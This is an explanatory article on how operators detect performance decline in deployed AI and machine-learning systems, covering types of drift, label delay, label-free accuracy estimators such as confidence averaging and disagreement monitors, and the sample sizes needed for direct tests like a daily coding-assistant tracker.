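# Measuring degradation of deployed AI models over time

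## What it means for a deployed AI system to get worse

A deployed AI system is the model its users interact with, together with the prompts, settings, serving software and hardware around it. Degradation is a decline in how well the system does its task, measured against a stated earlier level. Lenders, hospitals and software companies often run such systems for months or years after the last test before launch. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works on how to detect a decline during that time.

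That a decline can happen at all is slightly odd. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and in most services the weights stay fixed until somebody replaces them. Nothing in the file wears out. Feed a credit-scoring model the same loan application in ten years and it will return the same score. Operators nonetheless watch accuracy sink, and chatbot users complain that last month's version was better. ("Model collapse", a loss of quality in new models whose developers train them on AI-generated text, is a different matter.)

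An AI system's accuracy can change even when its weights stay fixed. Let f be the rule the system uses to turn an input X into an output, and let Y be the right answer. Accuracy is the probability that f(X) = Y over the cases the system receives. It depends on f, on how often each kind of input arrives, P(X), and on which answer is right for a given input, P(Y|X). Fixed weights determine only part of f, and they don't determine P(X) or P(Y|X).

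### Four causes of decline

Input shift, usually called covariate shift in the technical literature, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for developers of machine-learning systems, gives the example of a model that receives lower-quality images after deployment. Suppose a model reads 95% of sharp scans correctly and 70% of blurred ones. If the share of blurred scans rises from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy drops from 92.5% to 85%, although accuracy on each kind of scan is unchanged. Overall accuracy would rise if the share of sharp scans grew instead, so an input shift does not by itself show that performance has worsened.

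Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same kind of case now has a different right answer. A simple example is a chatbot that still names the previous finance minister the week after a reshuffle. Other cases are messier because people react to the system. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a data scientist at a large bank explains that customers understood that frequent account use raised their credit limit, which left the score open to manipulation. Frequent use then no longer indicates the same credit risk as it did in the training data. Accounts also get busier, so input shift and concept drift occur together.

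Changes to the system alter f itself. The same model name can refer to different weights over time. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the identifier "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has pointed to a succession of versions, and that Google documents a name that always points to its latest stable Gemini model. An operator can also compress the weights by storing each number in fewer bits to save memory (quantization), rewrite the prompt, change a setting, route some requests to a cheaper model, or move to other chips. Of the seven hosting companies that *Silent Updates* sampled, only one discloses the compression it applies to a deployed model.

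Such changes can be hard to see in an average score. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) counts how many of about 25,000 test answers switch between right and wrong after a change. Rerunning the unchanged system switched 1.3% of the answers, running it on a different type of chip switched 2.7%, and compressing its weights to four bits switched 12.6%. Most of the switches after compression cancelled out, with 1,816 in one direction and 1,378 in the other, so accuracy changed by only 1.7 percentage points. AI companies have confirmed quality drops caused by changes to their own software and settings.

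The remaining cause acts within a single long session. A language model's context is the text it can see when it produces its next output, and in a long conversation that text increasingly consists of the model's own earlier replies, including its mistakes. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn dialogues in which they had to keep track of something like a budget or a warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, even though the questions did not get harder. When an exact summary of the current state replaced the transcript, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher than with the transcript. The models were small or old by the standards of 2026 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B, Gemma 3 12B), so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current systems. This is technically an input shift, since the transcript is part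 of X. It deserves separate treatment because it depends on the length of the conversation rather than the time since deployment, and a new conversation starts with an empty transcript.

### Direct tests, baselines and proxies

A label is the correct answer or true outcome for one case, such as whether a borrower defaulted or what a biopsy found. A direct test compares the system's outputs with labels. The baseline is the level of performance, measured at a known time, with which later performance is compared to detect a decline. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the setting of baselines among the gaps in current practice.

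How much a system has degraded depends on the baseline. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests a small language model that, unusually, keeps updating its weights after deployment. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the original model scored 66.5%, the same model compressed to four bits scored 64.7%, and the compressed model scored 57.9% after its updates. The score fell 8.6 points from the original model but 6.8 from the compressed one, which is the fair baseline for judging the updates. The updated model also beat both earlier versions on a set of easy science questions, so whether it got worse depends on what it is used for.

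A proxy is a quantity that is easier to observe than performance and that an operator uses in its place. Several are in use or on offer:

- Input statistics, which compare this month's cases with those of a reference period. A drift alarm goes off when the difference crosses a threshold, without any check on the answers.
- The model's own confidence, as the probability it attaches to an answer.
- Model age, counted from training or from the last update.
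- Session length, or the hours a system has been running.
- Thinking tokens (the units of text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers) and response time.
- User complaints, and their opposite, the clicks with which users or reviewers approve an output.

For fraud and credit models, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) adds disagreement between two models on the same case, early outcomes from the cases that resolve fastest, and stand-in labels generated by rules or other models. Input statistics are available within minutes or hours, while complaints arrive days or weeks after the decline. Complaints come from people who have seen the output and may know that it is wrong, but the sample is skewed. A participant in the NIST workshops expected most users to ignore automated surveys unless they were unhappy. Any accuracy estimate from proxies that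 use no labels provably depends on assumptions about what kind of change has taken place.

### Why operators do not simply run direct tests

Monitoring relies on proxies mostly because the labels needed to measure performance directly arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Hospitals sometimes shorten the wait with a surrogate label, an earlier or more convenient outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions readmission within 30 days as a substitute for outcomes at 90 days. A surrogate is also a proxy, and its link to the real outcome can drift.

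Labels also cost money. A lawyer has to read the chatbot's legal summary and decide whether it is correct. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants said that organisations may skip monitoring because of its price.

The system's decisions also make degradation harder to measure because they affect which labels exist and what their values are. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In a hospital, a warning may lead to treatment that prevents the event the model predicted, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

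An operator can test a system without waiting for new outcomes by running it every night on a fixed set of questions with known answers. This is the natural way to catch a change to the system, but it can't detect changes in P(X) or P(Y|X), because the fixed set holds both constant. An unchanged credit model tested every night on loans from 2013 will get the same score each time, however borrowers behave in 2016.

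### What a monitor has to get right

A monitor is a rule that turns measurements into an alarm. It can miss a decline, or raise a false alarm when nothing has got worse. It can also detect a decline late, and the time between the start of the decline and the alarm is called the detection delay. Running a monitor also requires labels, computing and staff attention. Improving a monitor in one of these respects usually makes it worse in another. For example, a lower alarm threshold catches more declines sooner but produces more false alarms. A company that checks fifty healthy models once a month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, should expect thirty false alarms a year.

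Şenol shows how to evaluate a monitor fairly. The experimenter first runs the monitor on dialogues in which nothing changes and picks the most sensitive threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate under a set limit. The experimenter then runs it on dialogues that contain a change. An alarm before the change counts as false, and an alarm within 33 turns after it counts as a detection. To count as an early warning, a signal must also trigger an alarm before a monitor of accuracy itself would. A detection rate is worth very little without the matching false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raised alarms constantly would detect every change.

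Late labels delay the detection of changes. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes a run of 100,000 cases in which labels arrived 10,000 cases late. The detector still found the changes, but about 10,000 cases late. In the meantime, the model went through longer stretches below 50% accuracy, which is worse than chance on a problem with two equally common answers.

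### A loan model in its first year

Suppose a lender uses a model's scores to grant 1,000 loans a month and learns after 12 months whether each borrower has defaulted. In March, rents in the region jump, and people who would have repaid a year earlier begin to default. Their applications show the same incomes and credit histories as before, but the same application now carries a higher risk of default, a change known as concept drift. The lender doesn't have all the labels for the March loans until the following March, and by then it has granted 12,000 loans based on outdated probabilities. Older loans reach their twelfth month sooner, but they give weaker evidence of the change because those borrowers paid the old rents for part of the year.

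Input statistics stay flat because the applications have not changed. They would have moved if the rent rise had also brought in different applicants, which is why *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) proposes input shift as an early indicator of concept drift. The model's confidence does not change either, because an application that got an 8% chance of default in February still gets 8% in June. The average prediction therefore stays the same while the true default rate rises.

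A model's age increases at the same rate whatever happens to rents, so the lender can use it at most to decide when a check is due. Running time, thinking tokens and response time are irrelevant for a scoring formula that does the same short calculation for every applicant, though they might matter if the lender also used a language model to read payslips. Complaints come mainly from people the lender turned down, and a borrower who has just received a loan that will prove unaffordable has no reason to complain yet. The loan officer who approves the loan sees the same unchanged application that the model scores.

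The most useful signal is probably the first missed payments, which show up within weeks and, unlike everything else the lender can watch, are partial labels. Solozobov cautions that borrowers who fail early may not be typical of those who fail later, and that the usual relation between early and final outcomes may change.

Data from real loans support the point about input statistics and confidence. Solozobov trained a simple model on 2008 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and tested it on the lender's loans from each year through 2018. The measure of input change was twice its alarm threshold in 2009 and stayed above the threshold every year after that, so a lender could not have used the alarm to decide when to act. This was a harsh test, since a working lender would have retrained the model during those ten years. In a separate trial, Solozobov flipped the recorded outcomes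 of up to 25% of loans without changing the applications, and none of the four proxies moved. This confirms the logic but is not new evidence, because none of the proxies uses outcomes and so none could have moved.

Even when the true outcomes are known, a model can get worse by one measure and not by another. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on Lending Club's loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. Between those years, the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers by risk as well as before, though the ranking was not very good in either year, but their predicted probabilities were off by seven to eight percentage points on average. That error would not affect a lender that only wanted to pick the safer half of its applicants,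 but a lender that used the probabilities to set interest rates would charge the wrong rates. Shifting all the predictions by one constant, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, removed between 64% and 93% of the error. Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish what caused the mismatch. The public data include only loans that had already reached an outcome and omit the length of each loan, so some of the apparent rise in defaults may come from which loans had finished by the time the lender released the file.

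## What can be inferred without checking the answers

For a year after the rent rise, the lender has plenty of applications and scores but hardly any outcomes. A better calculation on the same data would not, in general, have revealed the decline. Any estimate of accuracy from inputs and outputs alone needs an assumption about what has changed, and the methods in use differ mainly in that assumption.

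### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model sorts cases into two classes and its confidence scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. It handles 1,000 cases, all at 90% confidence, and gets 900 right. Then the right answer flips in 200 of those cases, but the cases look the same as before, so the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. If the flips affect right and wrong answers in proportion, 180 right answers become wrong and 20 wrong answers become right. That leaves 740 right answers, so accuracy falls to 74% while average confidence stays at 90%.

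Knowing that 200 of the 1,000 answers had flipped would not be enough to determine accuracy either. If all 200 had been right, accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%, but if 100 had been right and 100 wrong, it would stay at 90%. A larger sample doesn't help, because the inputs and outputs would be identical with or without the flips.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the operator knows the complete distribution of inputs and right answers before the change and the complete distribution of inputs after it, which is more than any real operator knows. Even then, the operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the change leave just one possible P(Y|X) for the new period. If two versions of P(Y|X) both fit the data, some classifier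 is more accurate under one than under the other, and the operator can't tell from the data which version is correct. So estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new cases.

The same problem can arise when the inputs change. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which two ordinary explanations of the change imply different accuracies. Their example uses bell curves, but an invented clinic can illustrate the same point. Half of the clinic's patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu cough, compared with 30% of the others. A model diagnoses flu whenever a patient coughs, and it is right 80% of the time. One month, the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 78%.

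Perhaps flu has spread, so that 80% of patients now have it, and flu patients cough as often as before. This is called label shift, where the mix of right answers changes but cases with a given right answer look the same as before. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%. Or perhaps there has been input shift, because a local doctor has begun to refer more patients with coughs, and a cough indicates flu as often as it used to. A cough means flu in 75% of cases and no cough means no flu in 87.5%, so accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875, or about 78%. The same records are therefore consistent with accuracy having risen by six points or fallen by two.

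### Reweighting the old answers

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old labelled cases still show how often the model is right on each kind of input, and the operator just has to count them in the new proportions. This is importance weighting. Each old case gets the weight w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x), and the estimate is the weighted share of right answers:

accuracy ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

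The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the scan-reading example, suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled scans from when 10% were blurred. The model read 855 of the 900 sharp scans and 70 of the 100 blurred ones correctly. Now that 40% are blurred, each old blurred scan gets a weight of 4 and each old sharp scan a weight of 2/3. The estimated accuracy is (855 × 2/3 + 70 × 4) / 1,000 = 85%, which matches the true figure and requires no new labels.

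The method works only if P(Y|X) is the same in both periods and every kind of input that now arrives also occurred among the old cases. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces a third kind of image, P_old is zero for those images and no weight exists. Even when both conditions hold, weighting makes the estimate less precise. By a standard rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 reweighted scans provide about as much information as 500 unweighted ones, because 100 blurred scans now determine 40% of the result.

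When the inputs are just two kinds of scan, the weights can be calculated by counting how often each kind appears. For photographs or free text, estimating how much more common a given input has become is a hard statistical problem. Garg and colleagues tested importance weighting on a toy problem where it could in principle give the exact accuracy, and found that the result depended heavily on how they grouped the scores into bins.

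Under label shift, the weights are P_new(y) / P_old(y). In the clinic, weighting by symptom gives an estimate of 78% and weighting by diagnosis gives 86%, so the operator has to choose between them before any test results come back.

In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) assume sparse joint shift, in which the right answers and a few features can change together. The remaining features must keep the same distribution among cases with the same answer and the same values of the features that changed. In their example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, those who leave otherwise look as they did before.

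The algorithm weights the old labelled cases so that, taken together, their inputs match those now arriving. Each weight can depend only on the case's answer and a few of its features. The algorithm then estimates the model's current accuracy from the weighted cases. If cases with different answers differ enough in the remaining features, only one set of weights fits. On real datasets, the algorithm cut the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

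This can catch some concept drift, since the same customer in the same state now has a different chance of leaving. It works because the drift also changes the mix of customers. If the inputs have not changed, the old data already fit with every weight equal to 1, so the algorithm detects no change. The lender in the rent example would get that result every month.

### Reading accuracy off the confidence scores

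Another family of methods uses the scores that the model attaches to its new answers. If each answer is right with the probability that its score c indicates, the expected share of right answers is the average score:

accuracy ≈ (1/n) Σ cᵢ

This estimator is called average confidence. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals for it in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*.

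Accuracy is a poor measure for a task like fraud detection, where a model that never flags anything is nearly always right. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) therefore uses the scores to fill in the whole table of hits and misses. Let pᵢ be the calibrated probability that transaction i is fraudulent, and let the model flag every transaction at or above a threshold t. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which applies CBPE to a star catalogue's version of the problem, gives the formulas:

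- caught frauds ≈ Σ pᵢ over flagged transactions
- false alarms ≈ Σ (1 − pᵢ) over flagged transactions
- missed frauds ≈ Σ pᵢ over the others
- correct passes ≈ Σ (1 − pᵢ) over the others

Suppose five transactions have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model flags those above a threshold of 0.5. The expected counts are 2.3 true positives, 0.7 false positives, 0.4 false negatives and 1.6 true negatives. Estimated accuracy is therefore 3.9 out of 5, or 78%. By the same estimate, about 77% of the flags are right (2.3 of 3), and the model catches about 85% of the fraud (2.3 of 2.7). *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification* (2025) treats each of these counts as a random variable, which gives a full probability distribution for any measure calculated from them.

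The resulting intervals cover the chance variation among cases whose scores are calibrated, so they don't widen when calibration fails. For the 1,000 cases with 200 flipped answers, a 95% interval around average confidence would run from about 88% to 92%, although the true accuracy is 74%. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which uses the same averaging to monitor safety classifiers, limits its guarantee to "within calibration, not through drift". Solozobov adds that the error is usually in the dangerous direction, with estimates too high when performance is falling.

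Calibration can fail even when P(Y|X) is fixed. A score of 90% is an average over all the inputs that receive it. Suppose two-thirds of them are sharp scans, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and one-third are blurred scans, which it gets right 80% of the time. The average is 90%. If the proportions are reversed, the average falls to 85%, although the model's accuracy on each kind of scan has not changed. Good calibration on last year's data is therefore not enough, even for a pure input shift. Either the scores have to be right for each kind of input separately, or the operator has to recalibrate them for the new mix. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach.

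Neural networks make this harder because their raw scores tend to be too high. On satellite images from a changed distribution, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence differed from true accuracy by a mean of 33.5 percentage points with raw scores and 12.8 points after a standard correction fitted on the old data. Rare classes also cause problems. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing methods generalise badly to medical images, where healthy cases far outnumber diseased ones, and fits a separate correction for each class. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, handles unfamiliar inputs with a crude but cautious rule that counts every case too far from the training data as an error, whatever its score.

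Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, gives up on the literal meaning of the scores and uses only their order. On old labelled data, the operator picks the threshold t at which the share of cases scoring below t equals the model's error rate. The estimate for the new period is then

error ≈ share of new cases with a score below t

If the model was wrong on 200 of 1,000 old cases, the threshold t is set so that 200 of those cases score below it. Suppose t is 0.62. If 270 of the next 1,000 cases score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 73%. The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, because only the totals have to match. This assumes that the same threshold will also make the totals match on new data.

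There is no general reason why the method should work on new data, but in the experiments it often did. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the mean error of its accuracy estimates on naturally shifted versions was 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence after correction. Results were much worse when the new data contained subgroups absent from training, such as unfamiliar species within a familiar category of animal. In one such test the error was 11.4 points, compared with 4.2 when the subgroups were familiar, and in another it was 18.3 compared with 10.3. An error of 18 points is too large for detecting a five-point decline in accuracy. Garg and colleagues also describe a toy problem in which the method overestimates accuracy because the values of the one reliable feature have moved into a narrower range.

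### Counting disagreements

Two models trained on the same data with different random starting points will usually agree on easy cases and split on some of the hard ones. This suggests using their rate of disagreement as an estimate of the error rate:

error ≈ share of new cases with f(x) ≠ f′(x)

With two classes, two models with the same error rate disagree at that rate only if half of each model's mistakes are shared by the other. Suppose each model is wrong with probability e, and both are wrong on the same case with probability b. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e − 2b, and this equals e only if b = e/2. Two models with 20% error can disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make identical mistakes, to 40%, if they are never wrong on the same case.

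In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, estimates based on disagreement were off by 4.8 points on naturally shifted versions of a dataset of small photographs, less than estimates based on average confidence. On Amazon product reviews, the disagreement estimates were off by 17.9 points, while those based on average confidence were off by only 2.4.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement for a more modest purpose. Their method, D3M, does not estimate accuracy. It is supposed to raise an alarm when a change in the inputs harms the model and to stay quiet when it doesn't. It needs no labels after launch and no access to the training data, which matters to a hospital that may not keep patient records on the device. There are three stages:

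1. **Train.** The developers give the model a last layer that produces a probability distribution over its class scores instead of a single set of scores. Users get the average prediction. Random draws from the distribution serve as alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** The developers take m unlabelled cases from the original population and make K random draws. For each draw they compute the share of cases on which it disagrees with the average prediction, DisRate(k) = (1/m) Σ [ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ], and they keep the highest share, φ. Many repetitions show how φ varies when nothing has changed.
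3. **Deploy.** The monitor computes φ in the same way for m new cases. It raises an alarm if the result lies in the top α of the calibration values, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts.

If models fit the old data equally well but make different predictions for the new cases, then the old data do not determine what to predict for those cases, and the deployed model's predictions for them are partly arbitrary.

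Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of the monitor for binary classification, which searches every model of a given type that has a low error rate on the original population. If none of these alternatives disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new inputs than on the old, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest achievable disagreement is greater on the new inputs, the monitor will probably catch the shift, given enough cases. The number of cases needed is proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement for any alternative and ε is the deployed model's original error rate. For a model that was originally wrong 10% of the time, the formula is informative only when ξ exceeds 20 percentage points.

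The theory assumes that the rule linking inputs to right answers has not changed, so it does not cover concept drift. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case where the method fails at any sample size. Some alternative model may disagree with the deployed model more on the new inputs than on the old ones, even though the highest disagreement that any alternative can reach is no greater on the new inputs. The detection rate then stays around the false-alarm rate. A poorly trained model makes this more likely because it leaves more room for disagreement on the old data.

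An alarm from D3M is evidence that the model's predictions on the new inputs are uncertain, which is weaker than evidence that it is making more mistakes. The theory defines a shift as harmful if some alternative model disagrees more with the deployed one on the new inputs, and a lemma is supposed to show that accuracy then falls. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between old and new inputs. But disagreement is such an event, so it can rise by at most κ, and the lemma's condition can never hold for a real shift. The reverse does hold if the true rule is unchanged and belongs to the class of models, in which case a fall in accuracy always comes with a rise in disagreement for some alternative.

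The practical version replaces the full search with random draws, some of which may not fit the old data well. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three datasets where accuracy was known to have dropped, with false alarms capped at 10%. With 50 new cases, it detected 69% of the shifts between hospitals in heart-disease data, 74% in a re-collected photograph test and 99% in tissue slides from other hospitals. With 20 cases, it detected 25%, 45% and 93%. The heart-disease results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs at 50 cases. An older method, Detectron, did better on two of the three datasets at 50 cases, but it requires the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

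A test on hospital records was closer to the intended use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in the following years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods it was compared with. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance dropped clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the drop.

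### When a substitute may replace the outcome

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial of a heart drug may need years to count deaths, so researchers may measure blood pressure after three months instead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that such a substitute is valid only if, once it is known, knowing the treatment does not help predict the real outcome. Among patients with the same blood pressure, those who took the drug must be as likely to die as those who did not. A drug that lowers blood pressure but causes fatal liver damage fails this condition.

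For a deployed model, let A = 1 mean that an answer is right, let S be the proxy, and let Z be the cause of the change, with "nothing happened" as one of its values. The condition becomes

P(A = 1 | S, Z) = P(A = 1 | S)

S must also be informative about A to be useful as a proxy. The methods described so far are all attempts to satisfy this equation. Importance weighting uses the whole input as S, so the equation holds only if there is no concept drift. For average confidence, the equation requires calibration to hold both before and after the change. In the example with 200 flipped answers, S is 90% in both periods, but accuracy is 90% in one and 74% in the other. The condition fails because Z carries information about accuracy that S does not.

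A proxy can meet the condition for one cause of degradation but not for another. The following table applies the condition to the proxies that operators use.

| Proxy | The condition can hold if | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | A familiar kind of input shift recurs, with a known effect on accuracy | Concept drift, or a shift towards easier cases that moves the statistics just as far |
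| Confidence | Scores stay calibrated on the new cases | Right answers flip, or unfamiliar inputs get high scores |
| Disagreement between models | The models share a constant fraction of their mistakes | All the models become wrong in the same way |
| Model age | Accuracy falls at the same rate whatever happens | A sudden event, such as the rent rise |
| Session length or running time | Sessions of equal length contain equally harmful text | The operator replaces the transcript with a summary |
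| Thinking tokens and response time | Effort has a fixed relation to success | New chips or settings alter speed but not answers |
| Complaints and clicks | Users notice and report a constant share of mistakes | Mistakes become harder for users to see |
| Early outcomes | Early and final outcomes keep the same relation | A payment holiday postpones the first missed payments |
| Stand-in labels | The source of the labels keeps the same error rate | The labelling model goes wrong together with the deployed one |

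The effect of a summary described in the row on session length actually occurred in Şenol's dialogues. Solozobov designed the loan experiment to include the problem with input statistics. One scenario disturbed the applications, and another disturbed them in the same way but also changed the outcomes. A proxy that uses only applications and scores must react identically to both, so its reaction cannot measure the harm.

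Complaints and early outcomes depend partly on whether the answer was right, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. They may still mislead, but they can reflect a change in the right answers. This matters most for fraud, where, as Solozobov notes, criminals can change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones.

As in medicine, nobody can check the condition without the real outcomes. An operator can show that a proxy tracked accuracy through past changes, which is useful, but the next change may have a cause that none of the past ones had.

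### The case for estimating anyway

Defenders of these methods accept the theorem but argue that operators often face a restricted class of changes and have to act before labels arrive. The estimates can be good when only the inputs shift and the scores are well calibrated. In Garg and colleagues' comparison on Amazon reviews, average confidence was off by 2.4 points after correction and average thresholded confidence by 1.6. In consumer credit, an estimate of that quality would be available one to three years before the outcomes.

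Simply averaging the model's confidence may be good enough. Kivimäki and colleagues compared this method with more complex estimators on two-class problems under input shift, and it beat them in many cases, though the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the case. They used synthetic data, which let them control the shift exactly but also guaranteed that the key assumption was true. Two of the four researchers work at NannyML, the company that develops the open-source monitoring library that implements CBPE, so independent tests on real data would be stronger evidence.

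Drift statistics, the realistic alternative to confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), are often less useful. Naveed and colleagues report that teams without labels use shifts in inputs and predictions as proxies for performance. But a drift statistic has no natural unit, so an operator who sees it double still doesn't know whether accuracy fell by one point or ten. How often drift alarms coincide with real declines is an empirical question. CBPE at least estimates performance in percentage points, which the operator can compare with the true figure once labels arrive. Repeated close matches support the assumption behind CBPE, at least for the kinds of change that occurred during that period.

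Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged may also be rare. Changes in rents, fraud or disease usually also affect who applies, what people buy or which symptoms they report. Solozobov injected artificial drift into a fraud dataset of about 590,000 transactions and found that a combination of proxies detected every disturbance that involved the inputs, whether or not the right answers had changed as well. The same combination missed every change confined to the right answers. These results support using proxies to decide when to look more closely, but not concluding that a model is working well because the proxies detect nothing.

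*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates a model's performance as data shifts gradually. At each step, it links new cases to earlier ones and uses the earlier cases' labels to judge the model's answers. The error of the estimate may grow linearly with time, so the method also tracks its uncertainty and requests true labels for the most doubtful cases when that uncertainty gets too high. It counts a case as doubtful when the earlier cases linked to it have contradictory labels. If the right answer changes for a kind of case whose old labels all agree, the uncertainty stays low and does not trigger a request for the labels that would reveal the change.

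## Direct tests: sample size, alarms and validity

A direct test can reveal a decline whatever the cause, if the tested cases resemble the ones users bring. Its main weakness is noise, because a test covers only a sample of cases, and detecting a fall of a few percentage points requires a surprisingly large sample.

### Fifty coding tasks a day

Marginlab, which describes itself as independent of the AI developers, tests Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, daily. Claude Code attempts 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems. A solution passes if automated tests show that the new feature works and nothing else has broken. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company uses the same command-line program as ordinary users. The score therefore covers the whole deployed system, and a fall doesn't show whether the model, the prompt or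 the surrounding software caused it.

In late January 2026, a Hacker News user reported that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about four percentage points over the previous month. Commenters in the thread, which frontpage reproduces, argued about whether 50 tasks a day could support that claim.

Marginlab treats each run as a toss of a biased coin. If the chance of success is p, then 95% of the scores from n runs will lie within this distance of p:

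margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the true pass rate is 58%. The table compares the resulting margins with the thresholds that Marginlab later published for a significant change.

| Runs | Time at 50 a day | Margin from the formula | Marginlab's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | ±13.7 points | ±13.8 points |
| 350 | 1 week | ±5.2 points | ±4.8 points |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | ±2.6 points | ±2.3 points |

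Claude Code's daily total would have to fall from 29 solved tasks to 22 for the change to be significant. A 30-day month gives 1,500 runs and a margin of ±2.5 points, so a four-point fall from a known baseline would be significant.

The margin is smaller than the fall a test can reliably detect. If the pass rate drops by exactly the margin, the measured score will cross the threshold only about half the time. To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ with 80% probability, the tester needs roughly

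n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

runs. For a fall from 58% to 54% this comes to about 1,200 runs, or 24 days at Marginlab's pace. A two-point fall takes about 4,800 runs, which is more than three months.

Both figures assume that the tester knows the baseline exactly. If the tester has to estimate it from earlier runs, detecting a four-point fall takes about 2,400 runs in each period. One participant in the thread noticed that the tracker's graph started on 8 January, three weeks before its latest update, and asked whether that day had been an unusually high point. If a tester used the first of those weeks as the baseline and compared it with the next two, the margin on the difference would be ±6.4 points, so a four-point fall would be within the margin.

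An original SWE-bench co-author advised Marginlab to run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Those 1,500 to 3,000 runs would be enough to detect a four-point fall from a known baseline within a day. The co-author also attributed some of the variation to accidents such as overloaded servers. Others replied that a tracker should count those, since users also get the worse answers that overload causes. But a single run each day can't distinguish an hour-long drop from a week-long one.

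### Running the same tasks again

The coin-toss formula treats 1,500 runs as 1,500 tasks drawn at random. Marginlab instead repeats a fixed set of 50 tasks, which changes the calculation in two opposite ways.

The daily score becomes less noisy. Let pᵢ be the chance that Claude Code solves task i. With m fixed tasks, the variance of the daily score is

(1/m²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Tasks that the model always solves or never solves contribute nothing to this sum. Suppose it always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but the daily margin shrinks from ±13.7 to ±8.3 points, and the 30-day margin from ±2.5 to ±1.5. The coin-toss formula gives the wider margins, so a tester who uses it here will raise too few alarms.

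Each task's record can also reveal a decline that is too small to detect in the daily average. If Claude Code starts to fail every day on two tasks that it used to solve every day, the average falls by only four points, well within the daily margin, but two such reversals would be very unlikely by chance.

However, 30 runs of 50 tasks give much less information about programming in general than one run of 1,500 tasks. In the same example, the estimated pass rate for all tasks of this kind has a margin of error of about ±11 points because tasks differ in difficulty, and further repetition hardly reduces it. The two reversed tasks are 4% of the sample, but the 95% interval for the share of all such tasks that have broken is about 0.5% to 14%. Repetition therefore helps detect a change but is a poor way to estimate how much users have lost.

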